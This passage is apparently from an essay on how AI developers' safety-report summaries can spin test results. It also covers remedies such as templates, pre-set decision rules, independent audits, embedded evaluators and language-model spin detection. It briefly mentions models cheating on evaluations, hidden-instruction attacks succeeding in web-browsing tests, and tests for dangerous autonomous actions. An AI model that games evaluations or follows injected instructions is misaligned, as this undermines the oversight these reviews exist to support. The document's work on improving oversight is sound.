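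### Does a template impose its own frame?

A template's designers choose which risks to ask about, in what order and against which baseline. If they ask for block rates, every developer will report them. A bad choice could do more harm in a template than in a single submission, because it would affect every reviewer in the same way. Reviewers might also assume that a risk with no box on the template doesn't matter, and it would then become what Andrew Maynard calls an orphan risk.

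These are good reasons to design templates carefully, but not to leave the choice of framing to the developer. Without a template, a developer can look at its results and then choose the framing that makes them look best. A template's designers can't tailor the framing to the results of a model that doesn't exist yet. Their framing may be poor, but it can't be changed for each model to hide the worst result, and outsiders can criticize it before anyone uses it.

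The argument fails if developers control the template, since they know which tests their models tend to pass. It also weakens as the template ages and AI systems develop new abilities. A reasonable compromise is to fix the core figures and their order, then require a free-form section on the most worrying result the template doesn't cover. Somebody without a stake in any release should revise the questions regularly.

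### What the reviewer can do

Members of a committee could read the test results without commentary and write down a provisional verdict before opening the developer's summary. Anyone who then changed their verdict would have to explain why, which would be difficult if the summary offered a reassuring tone but no good argument.

Forensic science offers some evidence that contextual information can change expert judgement. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the same expert had judged a match years earlier in real casework. They told the experts that the prints came from a famous mistaken match, and four of the five no longer called them a match. The sample was very small, and the study did not test the remedy.

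The OECD recommends a related procedure called a case conference, in which people judge the same information separately, share their verdicts, and then try to agree. It works only if they form their views before talking. The OECD calls case conferences promising but wants more research on their use in practice. Discussion didn't reduce the framing effect among the British development economists.

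Raw results take much longer to read than a summary, so a board might read them only for decisions that are close or hard to reverse. The developer still decides which tests to run, and it could send so many logs that nobody could form a view from them.

Reviewers may need to be especially careful with documents written by colleagues. In another Victorian experiment, nearly 1,100 public servants read a deliberately poor business case, with spelling errors and costs that didn't add up. Just over half recommended funding it when they thought an internal team had written it, compared with just under 40% when they thought an outside consultant had. The OECD suggests removing authors' names, but that would achieve little inside an AI company, where the committee knows who writes the risk reports.

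Each reviewer could independently write down what the company might do before seeing the developer's list. If three reviewers, working separately, each had a 50% chance of thinking of limited access, the chance that at least one of them would think of it is 88%. The OECD also recommends a checklist by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, with questions about whether the recommending team considered credible alternatives and whether self-interest could have affected its advice.

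The exercise takes perhaps an hour per reviewer. The developer can undermine it by declaring every new option impractical, so the committee should ask for an estimate of each option's cost and delay. No experiment has tested whether the exercise leads to better release decisions.

If a committee **sets the decision rule before testing**, a developer can't redefine success after seeing the results. The rule has to cover details such as the baseline, what happens if the evidence is inconclusive, and how to score cheating. The scoring of cheating made a large difference to METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

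Medical trials show how much difference it might make to commit to a main outcome in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large US government-funded heart disease trials. Before 2000, when researchers generally didn't have to name their main outcome publicly in advance, 17 of 30 trials (57%) reported a significant benefit. Afterwards, when they did have to, only 2 of 25 (8%) did. Other things also changed over those decades, including standard treatments, so advance registration may not explain the whole drop.

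A fixed rule can also stop a company from reacting sensibly to a surprise, so staff should be able to depart from it if they do so openly and give a written reason. The easiest way to game a rule is to set it loosely or to change it just before it would constrain the company. California requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to their framework, which makes such changes visible but doesn't prevent them.

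### What outsiders can do

**Adversarial review.** Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers hire outside "safety-case red-teamers" whose explicit goal is to find defeaters. Reviewers rewarded for finding flaws have less reason to stop looking once the argument seems good enough. This works just as well for a risk report, whichever side is right about safety cases.

There is little evidence on how well review works. Reviewers caught the errors that Murray and colleagues planted and the flaws in Anthropic's employee survey, but neither case shows how many flaws reviewers miss. A deep review also takes months of work.

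A developer can't resolve every doubt about its argument, so Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking these doubts, called defeaters, by how much they could damage the argument, how likely they are to prove valid, and how much effort they would take to resolve. A company could misuse such a list by resolving the easy ones and announcing that it had resolved 38 of 40. If an argument has seven independent parts and the developer is 99% sure of each, it can be about 93% sure of the whole. A single unresolved defeater that cuts its confidence in one part to 60% lowers its confidence in the whole to about 56%. The report should therefore describe the unresolved defeaters and not just count them.

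**Outside audits.** From January 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and lists the ban on misleading statements among the requirements to check. An auditor could therefore check whether a summary was misleading, but may well stick to easier checks, such as whether the developer published its report on time.

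The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. A field experiment on industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this arrangement strongly affects what auditors report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, found that auditors hired by factories tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The researchers assigned other auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

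This is the strongest evidence for any remedy here because it comes from a randomized trial of real decisions. But it supports a kind of audit that Illinois hasn't adopted, and measuring smoke is easier than judging whether a summary is fair. Illinois also lets the developer write the public summary of the audit's findings, though the developer must publish the auditor's redacted report alongside it, so readers can at least compare the two.

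**Embedded evaluators.** In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment, and OpenAI announced its four assessors in November. Evaluators who work inside a company can see results before anyone drafts a summary, so they are much more likely to notice what the summary leaves out.

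Nobody has yet measured whether giving outside evaluators close access to a company changes oversight decisions. METR and Redwood Research's pilot review of OpenAI suggests that evaluators with such access find real problems. The company has to give them sensitive material and staff time. It could also weaken the arrangement by choosing friendly evaluators, restricting whom they can talk to, or ending the access of those who criticize it. An evaluator who depends on continued access might soften a finding without being asked.

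The pool of evaluators is also small. Carnegie discloses that one author of its report has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another author is at Transluce, one of OpenAI's assessors. This doesn't show that their judgement was biased, but it will be hard to find evaluators who have no ties to the companies and don't expect any.

A language model can check whether a summary gives a different impression from the full document. *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* (Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 250 cancer trials, 104 of which had missed their main goal. The researchers used OpenAI's o1 model to classify each trial as successful or not, first from the conclusions alone and then from the title and full abstract. They treated the conclusions as suspicious if the model classified the trial as successful the first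 time and correctly classified it as unsuccessful the second.

The method flagged 10 trials. In 6 of them, the conclusions didn't mention the main outcome. Another reported only an improvement in a subgroup, and another didn't make clear which outcome was the main one. The last 2 were false alarms, in which the model had confused the new treatment with the one it was compared to.

The number of cases the method missed is harder to estimate. The researchers also checked 10 of the failed trials that the model had classified correctly, and found 1 whose conclusions reported only a favourable subgroup. Based on the published accuracy figures, the model classified about 92 failed trials correctly. If 1 in 10 of them had the same problem, the method missed about 9 cases, roughly as many as it found. This is only a rough guess because the sample was so small.

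Software could read a system card's executive summary and then the whole document, answering the same question each time, such as whether the new model did worse than its predecessor on any safety test. This would cost very little. But the software couldn't detect a result that the developer left out of the document entirely, and a developer could run the same software before publication and reword the summary until the two answers matched.

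Koechli and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for full automation. They also cite a study in which 22 language models were more susceptible to spin than people were. A model can answer a narrow factual question correctly and still form too favourable an impression of a treatment. A company should therefore use such software to point reviewers to suspicious passages, not to certify that a summary is fair.

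### One summary, rewritten

An invented developer might send its board this paragraph, using figures like those in the earlier examples:

> This is our safest model yet. Its safeguards block 99.5% of harmful requests, and it set a record on a leading test of resistance to hidden instructions. Novices using it did only 7% better at a dangerous task than those using the best competing model, a difference that was not statistically significant. Testers found no evidence that it takes dangerous actions by itself. We recommend releasing it on 1 October so that we don't fall behind.

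Apart from the opening boast and the prediction about competitors, every statement could be accurate. Under the remedies for authors and a decision rule fixed in advance, the same results would read like this:

> Before testing, we decided to release the model only if we were 95% confident that it takes a dangerous action in less than 1% of tasks. It took none in 30 trials, but we need 299 trials without a dangerous action to be that confident, so it has not met the rule. In a trial with 1,000 novices per group, 30 succeeded at a dangerous task with our model, compared with 10 without AI and 28 with the best competing model. The trial was too small to show which of the two models is more dangerous. Our safeguards blocked 99.5% of harmful test requests and let 0.5% through. If users make 2 million such requests a year, about 10,000 will get through. Hidden instructions succeeded in 6% of web-browsing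 tests, up from 1% for our previous model, although the new model set a record on another test of this kind. We ran 12 tests and describe five here. The appendix gives the other seven results and explains why we left each out. The board could delay the release by about three weeks while we run 269 more trials, give access only to vetted users in the meantime, release the model to everyone now and break our rule, or not release it.

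The new version is more than twice as long, and it still frames the decision. It opens with the unmet rule, which is fairer than opening with whichever test went best, because the company chose the rule before it had any results. The developer could still object that this opening makes the model sound dangerous, when a perfectly safe model would also have passed only 30 trials by this point. A board that read the original paragraph would have little reason to hesitate, while one that read the new version would have to decide whether releasing the model three weeks sooner is worth breaking the company's own rule.
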